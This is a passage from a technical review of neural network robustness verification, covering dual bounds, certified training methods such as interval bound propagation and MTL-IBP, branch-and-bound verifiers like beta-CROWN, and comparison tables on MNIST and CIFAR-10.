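The baseline took about 16 seconds per image on a GPU, and the multipliers took almost 9 minutes more. On five of the six networks, the result came within 10 points of the attack accuracy. The exception was the largest two-layer network, where the multipliers added only 3 points and left 32 undecided.

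The quality of the intermediate bounds mattered as much as the multipliers. When the team replaced the baseline's bounds with plain interval arithmetic, the verified accuracy of the 512-neuron network with one hidden layer fell from 74.6% to 57.0%. That is lower than the 60.2% that the better bounds achieved without any multipliers. Berrada and colleagues list this dependence on the intermediate bounds among their method's limitations.

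Adams and colleagues' objection to truncating the weight distributions applies fully here. The same 512-neuron network has about 406,000 weights, and the chance that all of them fall within three standard deviations of their means in an untruncated draw is around $10^{-477}$. A user could avoid this problem by deploying the network with the truncated distributions.

### Noise from a family of distributions

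In their last experiment, Berrada and colleagues replaced the attacker with random noise. The noise at each pixel was independent and at most 0.04 in size, and its distribution could be any member of a given family. The classifier was a convolutional MNIST network with 9,972 neurons, trained to have low confidence on inputs far from the training data.

A baseline that considered only the worst possible noise took 228 seconds and gave a guaranteed AUC of 5.4%. Linear multipliers, which use the mean of the noise, took 662 seconds longer and gave 5.6%. Adding an exponential term to the first multiplier raised the guarantee to 23.2% and took 761 seconds longer than the baseline. According to the team, no earlier verifier handled this problem, so the baselines are their own. They report no AUC under attack, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining shortfall comes from loose bounds.

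The team also required the noise to be sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=0.1$, but this excludes nothing, because mean-zero noise of size at most 0.04 is already sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=0.04$. The improvement must come from the zero mean and the independence of the noise across pixels, which make it unlikely that the noise pushes most pixels in a harmful direction at once. Setting $\sigma=0.04$ would have been equally valid and would have made the noise term in the exponent 6.25 times smaller for the same multipliers, probably tightening the bound.

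Independence is a strong assumption for images. The guarantee does not cover a change in lighting or a smudge on the lens, because these affect neighbouring pixels together.

### Following a system over many steps

The pendulum certificates cover only a single step. Verifying behaviour over time requires tracking the whole set of possible states from one step to the next. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) does this for neural feedback systems, in which a network controls a machine whose equations of motion are known.

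The running example is a simple car model whose four state variables are two position coordinates, a steering angle and a speed. The controller has one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The car starts anywhere in a small box of states and must reach a goal region within 50 steps of 0.2 seconds each, despite small disturbances to its speed.

The equations contain products such as speed times the cosine of the steering angle. The method encloses these nonlinear terms between upper and lower surfaces made of flat pieces. It represents each ReLU exactly, with a variable that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. A mixed-integer solver then computes a set that contains every state the car could be in. Akinwande and colleagues report that the method outperforms two established tools, OVERTVerify and CORA, on a set of such benchmarks.

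The car controller has 25 times as many hidden neurons as the pendulum model, but the two problems are not directly comparable because the car's equations are given and the network only sets the steering and speed. In the pendulum experiment, the network replaced the equations, so a proof about its predictions would apply to a real pendulum only with a separate bound on the model's error.

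## Certified training compared with verifying ordinary networks

Certified training adjusts a network until an easily computed bound is tight, while verifying an ordinary network means leaving it unchanged and looking for a tighter bound. DeepMind researchers pursued both strategies, and four of them (Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Rudy Bunel and Kohli) worked on major papers in each. Qin and colleagues obtained their tightest results on networks they had trained to be verifiable, whereas Dathathri and colleagues deliberately chose networks trained without regard to the verifier.

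### From a bound to a training loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures the network's error on each example. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for two labels is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, the right label's score minus the wrong label's. Training for robustness should minimize the largest loss over all permitted inputs, but computing that is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at the input an attack finds, which can be lower than the largest loss. Certified training uses an upper bound on the largest loss.

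Any verifier that computes limits on the network's scores also gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The bound is the cross-entropy computed from the lower limit of the right label's score and the upper limit of every wrong label's score. No permitted input can have a larger loss, because cross-entropy increases only when the right label's score falls or a wrong label's score rises. The limits are functions of the network's weights, so training can lower the bound by gradient descent.

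Suppose the last hidden layer has a single neuron $x$ between 0 and 2, the right label scores $x+1$ and the wrong label scores $x$. Bounding each score separately gives a worst case of 1 for the right label and 2 for the wrong one, so the margin is $-1$ and the loss is 1.31. The true margin is always 1 and the true loss is 0.31, because both scores rise and fall together. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) avoids this error by subtracting the formulas for the two scores before bounding the result, which gives the correct margin of 1 in this example.

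### A second network that predicts the multipliers

The 2018 dual can give tighter bounds than intervals, but only after a search for good multipliers. During training, the search would have to start again for every image whenever the weights change. In another 2018 paper, Dvijotham and colleagues instead trained a second network, the verifier, to predict a full set of multipliers from the classifier's activations and the correct label.

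A network can predict the multipliers because they do not have to satisfy constraints or be exactly optimal for the bound to be valid. A bad prediction can only make the bound looser.

The two networks train together on a weighted sum of the cross-entropy and a penalty that grows with the dual bound $D$. Updates to the verifier's weights tighten the bound, while updates to the classifier's weights make it more accurate and easier to verify. (The paper prints the penalty as $\log(1+D)$, which is undefined once $D$ reaches $-1$, as it may when a specification holds comfortably. The intended formula is probably $\log(1+e^D)$.)

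The team tried three verifiers. The simplest sets every multiplier to zero, which gives the interval bounds. Another predicts each layer's multipliers from that layer's activations. The most elaborate passes information backwards and then forwards through the layers, as dynamic programming would when solving the dual problem. The table gives verified accuracy with the predicted multipliers for classifiers trained on the penalty alone. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

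| Multipliers | MNIST, $\epsilon=0.1$ | SVHN, $\epsilon=0.01$ | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon=0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all zero | 95.0% | 54.1% | 27.8% |
| predicted layer by layer | 95.6% | 57.1% | 29.2% |
| predicted backwards and forwards | 95.3% | 58.5% | 28.6% |

Learned multipliers helped on every dataset, but on CIFAR-10 they improved on interval bounds by at most 1.4 percentage points. Verification after training also improved on the predictions, raising the verified accuracy of the best SVHN network from 58.5% to 62.4%.

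When the team gave the cross-entropy and the penalty equal weight, the CIFAR-10 classifier reached a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 48.6% and a verified accuracy of 26.7%. Adversarial training of the same architecture gave a clean accuracy of 61.0%, but the verifier proved nothing about the resulting network. The two networks had similar accuracy under attack, at 32.7% and 31.9%. Certified training therefore made the network verifiable, but it lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and did not make the network noticeably harder to attack.

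### Training on interval bounds

Later that year, Gowal and colleagues dropped the second network and trained on interval bounds alone. These bounds take about as much computation as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training, 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for training with a version of Wong and Kolter's bound. This speed made larger networks and longer training runs practical.

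Write $z$ for the scores on the unaltered image, $\hat z(\epsilon)$ for the worst-case scores at radius $\epsilon$, $y$ for the correct label and $\ell$ for cross-entropy. The loss is

$$\kappa\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\epsilon),y).$$

Training starts with $\kappa=1$ and $\epsilon=0$, so it is ordinary at first. On CIFAR-10, this phase lasts 5,000 steps. Over the next 50,000 steps, $\epsilon$ rises steadily to 10% above the radius used in testing, while $\kappa$ falls to 0.5 or 0, whichever gives the better network. Both stay fixed for the last 45,000 steps.

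The slow increase in $\epsilon$ is essential. In tests on MNIST with a radius of 0.4, no network trained without it exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is what a classifier scores by always answering "1". Intervals usually grow from layer to layer, so at full radius the worst-case scores computed for an untrained network are far from any it could actually produce. Starting with tiny intervals lets training limit their growth as $\epsilon$ increases.

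Training on the interval loss also makes the interval bounds tighter. If two neurons always move together and have weights of 1 and $-1$, their contributions cancel in the network but still widen the interval, so training reduces the network's reliance on such cancellation. On the CIFAR-10 network trained for perturbations of 8/255, interval bounds alone proved 31.6% of test images robust, and an exact mixed-integer solver raised this only to 32.0%.

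Restricting the weights also reduces what a network can compute. Gowal and colleagues found that these networks had very sparse first-layer filters, and concluded that interval training strongly limits a network's capacity and works better with larger networks.

Their largest network for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN had 230,000 hidden units. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.3$, verified accuracy rose from the previous best of 80.7% to 92.0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported an increase from 21.8% to 32.0%, but their own learned verifier had already reached 26.7% at the slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255, so the improvement was closer to 5 points. At 2/255, verified accuracy was 50.0%, below the 53.9% that Wong and colleagues had reported. On SVHN, the interval method only matched the learned verifier, at 62.4%.

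Certified training lowered the networks' clean accuracy to 70.2% at 2/255 and 49.5% at 8/255, compared with 84.5% and 79.7% after adversarial training on the same architectures. The gap was even larger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, which the team shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. They used a larger network for this task, with 1.8 million hidden units. At a radius of 1/255, its verified accuracy was 6.1%, well above the 0.1% that a constant answer would get, but its clean accuracy was 16.0%, compared with 48.5% after adversarial training.

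### Why the loosest bound often trains best

It was surprising that interval bounds did so well, because they are nearly useless on ordinary networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five relaxations by training networks with each and then certifying them with the same relaxation. They measured tightness separately on an ordinary MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The first two columns of percentages give certified accuracy for convolutional networks:

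| Relaxation | Tightness (higher is tighter) | MNIST, $\epsilon=0.3$ | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | no |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | no |

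hBox uses intervals for ReLUs that can switch but keeps exact linear relations elsewhere. CROWN-IBP (R) takes its intermediate bounds from intervals and runs CROWN only for the output. Intervals gave the best result in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, and CROWN-IBP (R) won the other by 0.7 points.

The comparison with hBox shows that the problem lies in the optimization. hBox is provably tighter than intervals, so it certifies every image that intervals certify on the same network. The weights that interval training found would therefore score at least 86.8% with hBox. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so gradient descent must have missed better weights. Jovanović and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse.

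"On the Paradox of Certified Training" traces the difficulty to two properties of the loss. The first is continuity, which means that a tiny change in a weight should not make the bound jump. CROWN bounds a switching ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 or 1. It chooses 0 if the lower limit of the ReLU's input is at least as far from zero as the upper limit, and 1 otherwise. For the network $1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, with $x$ between $-1$ and 1 and a trainable parameter $w$, CROWN chooses slope 0 at $w=0$ and gives a lower bound of 1 on the output, which is exact. At $w=0.01$ it chooses slope 1, and the bound drops to 0.01, although the true minimum is still 1. Interval arithmetic gives 1 in both cases. The gradient computed at $w=0$ does not reflect the drop.

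The other property, sensitivity, describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a line, the interval bounds change piecewise linearly. Wong and Kolter's method scales each switching ReLU by $\overline z/(\overline z-\underline z)$, a ratio of limits that depend on the weights. Later layers combine many such ratios and divide the results by one another, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the paper's formula allows a degree of up to 18 million. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

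The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Intervals are the only relaxation with both favourable properties, so any other feature unique to intervals would fit the results equally well. Jovanović and colleagues isolated continuity better in a separate experiment. They loosened the interval bounds by a fixed amount before every ReLU and compared this with variants that were always tighter but contained jumps. With a loosening of 1, the continuous version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. The variant with the fewest jumps certified 81.8%, so its extra tightness outweighed its discontinuity. The variant with the most jumps certified 57.0% on average, and its results varied widely between runs. With a loosening of 0.01, the jumps were correspondingly small and all versions certified between 85% and 86%. Jumps can therefore hurt training, but their effect depends on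 their size and number.

Tighter bounds can also help if the optimization remains manageable. The learned verifier's multipliers gave better results than setting the multipliers to zero on all three datasets, and some defences that train on both interval and CROWN bounds do better than those that train on interval bounds alone.

### The case for verifying ordinary networks

In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues gave three reasons for trying to verify networks that weren't trained for verification. The first was that certified training limits which training methods developers can use, and some methods that produce empirically robust networks don't produce easily verified ones. A verifier that handled such networks would let developers train for accuracy and robustness without also having to make a particular bound tight.

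They also argued that developers often cannot change the training procedure. A production system may depend on a highly specific pipeline, and adding interval bounds could mean rebuilding and retuning all of it. The experiments with SDP-FO do not test this claim about engineering practice.

The third argument concerns specifications that have no simple formula, such as all the ways a face may look under different lighting. Researchers have instead trained generative models, such as VAEs, and described a change in lighting or skin tone as a change in the latent code. If $g$ is the generator and $f$ the classifier, the specification requires $f(g(\zeta))$ to give the right label for every code $\zeta$ in some set. The verifier then has to bound both networks together, and certified training of $f$ does not make $g$ easier to bound. Retraining $g$ to be verifiable could change the images it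 generates, which would change the meaning of the specification.

Randomized smoothing instead changes the predictor, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier and holds only with high probability. Jovanović and colleagues point out that the extra computation at each prediction rules the method out for some applications.

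### Attacks and interval bounds in one loss

Certified training has since moved towards adversarial training. MTL-IBP, a 2024 method, adds the adversarial loss and the interval loss with weights $1-\tau$ and $\tau$. CC-IBP applies the same weights to the margins, then computes the loss. Suppose an attack leaves a margin of 1, while interval bounds guarantee only $-1$. The adversarial loss is then 0.31 and the interval loss is 1.31. With $\tau = 0.1$, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.41. CC-IBP gives a combined margin of 0.8 and a loss of 0.37.

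*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) calls such losses expressive. An expressive loss has a parameter that moves it continuously and monotonically from the adversarial loss up to the loss computed from the bound. A small parameter value regularizes the network only mildly, so the network keeps more of its accuracy. SABR, a somewhat older method, reduces the regularization by running an attack and computing interval bounds only for a small box around the input that the attack finds.

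These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't guarantee robustness, and a separate verifier has to prove it after training. Even in 2018, interval bounds proved only 44.1% of CIFAR-10 images robust to perturbations of up to 2/255, while the mixed-integer solver, with linear programming as a fallback, proved 50.0% on the same network. Current work usually combines mild certified training with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases wherever the bound is too loose.

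The latest methods also use an ordinary adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains a verifiable network, the student, to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which matches output probabilities instead. It trains the student to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original image. An interval loss on the correct label keeps the student verifiable. Melis and colleagues found that, under the same conditions, matching outputs gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than matching hidden values. The teacher needs no certificate because the verifier checks only the student.

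### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Earlier published comparisons of these methods used different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. The benchmark *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) tuned each of the main methods systematically and retrained them all on one architecture. It then ran MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. PGD is standard adversarial training, and EDAC is a stronger variant. An ordinary network of the same architecture has 91.3% clean accuracy.

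| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Attack, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0 |
| EDAC | 89.2% | 72.4% | about 0 | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

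The 2026 methods do slightly better. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT reaches 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.7% clean and 35.8% certified accuracy at 8/255. CC-Dist reaches 81.6% clean and 64.6% certified accuracy at 2/255.

Such small differences may not be real. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tuning on the test set almost always gave better apparent trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy than tuning on a separate validation set. The paper concludes that earlier published results were substantially inflated. Fair tuning also shrinks the gaps between methods. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in verified accuracy at 2/255 was 10.4 points in the original publications and 8.4 points in the CTBENCH comparison.

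The cost in clean accuracy is too large for tuning to explain. Compared with EDAC, MTL-IBP loses about 10 points at 2/255 and 25 points at 8/255. Progress at the larger radius has also been slow, with the best verified accuracy in these comparisons rising from 32.0% in 2018 to 35.8% in 2026. (These figures are for ReLU networks. De Palma notes that methods based on Lipschitz limits, which cap how fast the output can change, do better at 8/255.)

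Better verifiers can add little to the results of certified training at 8/255. For MTL-IBP, verified accuracy is only 0.6 points below accuracy under attack, compared with 3.3 points at 2/255. A better verifier cannot raise verified accuracy by more than this gap, so any larger improvement must come from training.

For adversarially trained networks, the verifier limits how much can be proved. Mao and colleagues reported verified accuracy of about zero because MN-BaB certified none of the first ten images within the time limit. If those images are typical, the true share it could certify might still be as high as about 26%. SDP-FO has proved more on other adversarially trained networks, with a best result of 47.8% at 2/255, but that network's clean accuracy was only 67.8%. MTL-IBP has higher verified and clean accuracy, though the architectures differ. Verification also takes far less time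 after certified training. In 2018, a nearly optimal bound took only about 15 milliseconds per image on the learned verifier's MNIST network, while SDP-FO could take hours on a convolutional network.

A sufficiently tight verifier for ordinary networks would still be valuable. If it could prove the EDAC networks robust on every image they still classified correctly under attack, their verified accuracy would be 72.4% at 2/255 and 42.5% at 8/255. Both are at least 6 percentage points above the best certified-training figures here, and the networks would keep their clean accuracies of 89.2% and 79.0%.

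## How the dual bounds entered branch-and-bound verifiers

A verifier with a loose relaxation can still reach a tight bound by splitting the problem into cases. Branch and bound starts from an upper bound on the specification function $F$. If the bound is above zero, the method picks an undecided ReLU, one whose input $z$ can take either sign, and splits the problem into the case $z\ge0$, where the ReLU is on, and the case $z\le0$, where it is off. The ReLU is linear within each case, so it no longer needs a triangle relaxation. The method bounds $F$ in each case, drops any case whose bound is at or below zero, and splits the rest again. It ends with a proof when no case remains, or with a counterexample if it finds a permitted input that makes $F$ positive.

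The two-ReLU network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ has a true maximum of 2 and an LP bound of 3. Splitting only the first ReLU leaves the overall bound at 3:

| Case | LP bound |
|---|---|
| no split | 3 |
| first ReLU off | 2 |
| first ReLU on | 3 |
| first on, second off | 2 |
| both on | 2 |

When the first ReLU is on, it outputs 2 for the input $(1,1)$. The second ReLU's input is then 0, but its triangle relaxation still allows an output of 1. Splitting the second ReLU as well removes that relaxation, and the overall bound falls to exactly 2.

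The method is complete because a linear program gives the exact answer once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. But the number of cases can grow exponentially, so the search finishes in reasonable time only if it can rule out most of them early.

A verifier can split an input's range instead of a neuron. This works well for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. De Palma and colleagues report that splitting neurons is preferable for convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons.

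### Mixed-integer and SMT solvers

Early complete verifiers handed the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program describes an undecided ReLU with limits $l<0<u$ by adding a variable $\delta$, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off:

$$x\ge0,\qquad x\ge z,\qquad x\le u\,\delta,\qquad x\le z-l\,(1-\delta),\qquad \delta\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $\delta$ may take any value between 0 and 1, these conditions reduce to the triangle. A mixed-integer solver typically does branch and bound with LP bounds. It starts from this relaxed linear program, picks a $\delta$ with a fractional value, and solves the problem again with $\delta=0$ and with $\delta=1$.

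SMT solvers such as Reluplex also split ReLUs into cases, but they combine the splitting with logical reasoning. NeuralSAT, a current verifier, uses conflict-driven clause learning. When it finds that a combination of on and off choices is impossible, it records a rule that keeps the search from trying that combination again.

In 2018 Rudy Bunel and colleagues, including DeepMind's Kohli, published *A unified view of piecewise linear neural network verification*. In *Fast and Complete* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues credit that paper with bringing many complete verifiers into one branch-and-bound framework. Verifiers in this framework differ mainly in how they choose a split and how they bound each case, so researchers could replace the bound without redesigning the search.

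### What the search needs from a bound

The same group's next verifier, BaBSR, solved a linear program for every case and always split the case with the worst bound. It chose which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would help, using a fast approximation of Wong and Kolter's bound. It also ran the network on each linear program's solution, which sometimes produced a counterexample.

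Linear programming was the slow part of branch-and-bound verification. A dual solver can bound hundreds of cases together on one GPU, and the search can stop working on a case as soon as its bound reaches zero.

When a verifier splits a case, the multipliers from that case are a useful starting point for the new ones. Each new case allows fewer values, so the same multipliers can't give a looser bound than they did before the split. In the two-ReLU network, the 2018 dual reaches its best bound of 3 at $\mu_1=\mu_2=-\tfrac12$. These multipliers still give 3 when the first ReLU is off, but raising $\mu_1$ to 0 lowers the bound for that case to 2.

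BaDNB, a 2021 verifier by De Palma and colleagues, used Lagrangian decomposition to compute bounds within branch and bound. It also introduced filtered smart branching, which uses a quick score to shortlist a few neurons, computes fast bounds for the subproblems that splitting each one would create, and splits the neuron that improves the bounds most. According to the paper, BaDNB cut average verification times by up to a factor of 50 compared with earlier complete verifiers.

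In another 2021 paper, *Scaling the convex barrier with active sets*, De Palma and other Oxford researchers used a dual solver for the joint hull of a neuron and all its inputs, a tighter relaxation than the triangle. The solver keeps a small active set of the hull's many inequalities and adds others as needed.

### CROWN's slopes as dual variables

Work on bound propagation separately arrived at the same dual. CROWN, published in 2018, uses Wong and Kolter's backward pass but sets $\alpha$, the slope of the lower bound on an undecided ReLU, to either 0 or 1. Like their pass, it evaluates the 2018 dual at one particular choice of multipliers.

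Xu and colleagues, from Northeastern University, UCLA and Columbia, treated every slope $\alpha$ as a variable between 0 and 1 and tightened the bound by gradient steps, a method now known as α-CROWN. They credit Salman and colleagues with showing that the slopes are equivalent to the dual variables of the linear program. When the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best slopes therefore give the same bound as the linear program.

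α-CROWN can go below that optimum because it also computes the intermediate bounds by backward passes, whose slopes it can optimize too. Better slopes in early layers shrink the triangles in later ones. A linear program can't do this, because treating the intermediate bounds as variables would make its constraints nonlinear.

*Fast and Complete* calls Lagrangian decomposition concurrent work and criticises it for typically needing hundreds of iterations per case. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 networks, its own method, α-CROWN, was about as fast as decomposition on the hardest properties of the smallest network, taking 634 seconds compared with 628. On a deeper network, α-CROWN took 82 seconds on average, compared with 230 for decomposition.

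### A multiplier for each split

α-CROWN made only partial use of a split. It treated the chosen ReLU as linear, but it ignored the fact that the condition $z\ge0$ or $z\le0$ also rules out some inputs. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete, because the search can run out of ReLUs to split without reaching an answer. Their verifier switched to linear programming when the list of open cases grew too long.

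The network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ from the introduction shows the problem. The input ranges from $-1$ to 1, and the specification function is $F=y-x-0.25$. Suppose CROWN uses a slope of 0 for the second ReLU. With the first ReLU off, the bound is 0.75, so the search also splits the second. If both are off, then $F=-x-0.25$. Only $x=0$ satisfies both split conditions, but CROWN maximizes over the whole input range, so the bound is still 0.75, reached at $x=-1$, and no ReLUs remain to split.

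Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add a multiplier $\beta\ge0$ for each split. If the case requires $z\ge0$, then $\beta z$ is never negative within the case, so adding it to $F$ gives a valid upper bound even after we drop the condition. If the case requires $z\le0$, we add $-\beta z$ instead. In the backward pass, let $a$ be the coefficient that arrives at the ReLU's output. The coefficient passed on to its input becomes

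$$\nu=\begin{cases}a+\beta&\text{if the case fixes the ReLU on,}\\-\beta&\text{if the case fixes the ReLU off.}\end{cases}$$

The pass then continues as before. In the stuck example, the second ReLU's input is $-x$, so the added term is $\beta x$ and the objective becomes $(\beta-1)x-0.25$. At $\beta=1$ the bound is $-0.25$, which proves the case.

The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect impossible cases. If one split requires $x-0.5\ge0$ and another requires $-x-0.5\ge0$, giving both constraints the same multiplier $\beta$ adds $-\beta$ to the bound. Raising $\beta$ then lowers the bound without limit, so the verifier can discard the case without solving a linear program.

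Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reach the optimum of the linear program with the split conditions included. Lagrangian decomposition has the same optimum. It represents a split by changing the neuron's limits, for example to $[0,u]$ when the ReLU is on. Setting the decomposition's multipliers to $\rho=-\nu$ then reproduces the β-CROWN bound exactly, so β-CROWN searches part of the same dual space.

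The paper derives this bound once by bound propagation and once from the dual of the linear program, and does not present it as building on DeepMind's. It credits Salman and colleagues with the special case $\beta=0$, cites the 2018 dual only in a list of bound-propagation methods, and describes BaDNB as concurrent work. It openly takes its search method from the Oxford and DeepMind researchers, including the branch-and-bound framework and the two rules for choosing a neuron, BaBSR's and filtered smart branching. The evidence suggests that the two groups developed their bounds in parallel from shared starting points. By contrast, Jordan and colleagues build ZonoDual directly on the equations of Lagrangian decomposition.

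Wang and colleagues list results for 100 robustness properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each. The verifiers below all choose neurons by BaBSR's rule, so the main difference is the bound:

| Bound | Average time | Average number of cases | Cases per second | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear program | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 0.4 | 36% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 808 s | 195,480 | 242 | 20% |
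| α-CROWN | 695 s | 119,523 | 172 | 17% |
| active sets | 382 s | 12,005 | 31 | 7% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s | 509,609 | 2,254 | 6% |

Each rate is the average number of cases divided by the average time. The figures for the competing methods come from their own papers, so differences in hardware and programming also affect the times. Still, the range is wide enough to show that both tightness and speed matter. The active-set solver needed about a sixteenth as many cases as decomposition and finished in half the time. β-CROWN went through far more cases and was even faster. With filtered smart branching, decomposition took 309 seconds and β-CROWN 118.

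With filtered smart branching, β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per property on average. At three hours each, bounding that many cases with SDP-FO would take 71 years. To compete, a semidefinite bound would have to eliminate nearly all of these cases.

### The SDP-FO networks revisited

Branch and bound can also serve as an incomplete verifier if it stops early, because the worst bound among the open cases is valid for the whole problem. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN in this way on seven networks from the SDP-FO paper. They used the first 200 test images. PRIMA is the verifier, mentioned earlier, that bounds groups of neurons jointly. Each pixel may change by up to 0.3 on MNIST and up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10:

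| Network | Training | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A | adversarial | 43.4% | 44.5% | 70.5% (21 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | adversarial | 32.8% | 38.0% | 46.5% (32 s) | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | adversarial, wide | 46.0% | 53.5% | 54.0% (12 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | adversarial | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.0% (6 s) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | adversarial, wide | 40.0% | 45.0% | 46.0% (6 s) | 49.5% |
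| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | mixed | 39.6% | 37.5% | 41.5% (50 s) | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | mixed, wide | 47.8% | 48.5% | 50.5% (6 s) | 57.5% |

The team estimated that rerunning SDP-FO on 200 images would take 5,400 GPU hours, so it copied SDP-FO's verified accuracies from the 2020 paper. Those figures come from different samples of images, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the gaps of 27 points on MNIST and 14 on CNN-B are too large for sampling to explain. SDP-FO takes more than 20 hours to check one image against every wrong label, so β-CROWN was over a thousand times faster on every network.

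In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN and SDP-FO on the same 100 random test images for each of two networks, bounding the score of the strongest wrong label. β-CROWN gave the tighter bound for every image and took 3 minutes per image, while SDP-FO averaged 178 minutes. The plain LP relaxation gave much looser bounds than either.

These results help explain why SDP-FO's verified accuracy on CNN-B was 31.2 points below the attack accuracy. β-CROWN verified about 14 points more, so if the samples are comparable, that much of the gap came from loose bounds rather than a weak attack. Another 18.5 points remain undecided. The semidefinite relaxation can be tighter than the triangle relaxation on an unsplit problem, as the two-ReLU network shows, but on these networks, computing many quick bounds verified more inputs than computing a single slow one.

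### Cutting planes and clipping

Verifiers have since used cutting planes to tighten the bounds during the search. A cut is a linear inequality that the real network always satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. The joint-hull inequalities that gave the exact bound of 2 for the two-ReLU network are cuts. A dual method can add cuts to the objective with multipliers, as β-CROWN does with split conditions.

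GCP-CROWN added general cuts to bound propagation in 2022, and its 2024 successor, BICCOS, derives cuts from the search. For example, if the search has ruled out a violation with one ReLU on and another off, the inequality $\delta_1+(1-\delta_2)\le1$ excludes that combination from other cases.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to shrink the region that each case covers. If a case requires $x_1+x_2\ge1$ and both inputs lie between $-1$ and 1, neither input can be negative, so the verifier only needs to search a quarter of the original box. Shrinking the region also tightens the intermediate bounds, which took too much computation for most earlier verifiers to recompute for every case. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that the method can reduce the running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions.

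Among other recent work, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) changes the relaxation, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) changes how the verifier chooses splits. SDP-CROWN gives bound propagation some of the tightness of the semidefinite relaxation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to nonlinear systems controlled by a neural network, and *GEAR* (2026) applies linear bound propagation to general nonlinear optimization.

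### The yearly competition

Researchers have compared verifiers since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). OVAL, a verifier built on Lagrangian decomposition, competed in the first year. α,β-CROWN, which grew out of the work of Xu, Wang and their colleagues, won in 2021.

Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and an incorrect answer loses 150. A tool that runs out of time earns nothing, and since 2025 there has been no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, which is a set of related instances, the best tool scores 100 and the others are scaled in proportion.

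The time limits of a benchmark should add up to at most six hours, though two of the 2026 benchmarks list 15 and 11.5 hours. The limits per instance are therefore short:

| 2026 benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | about 2 minutes |
| sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
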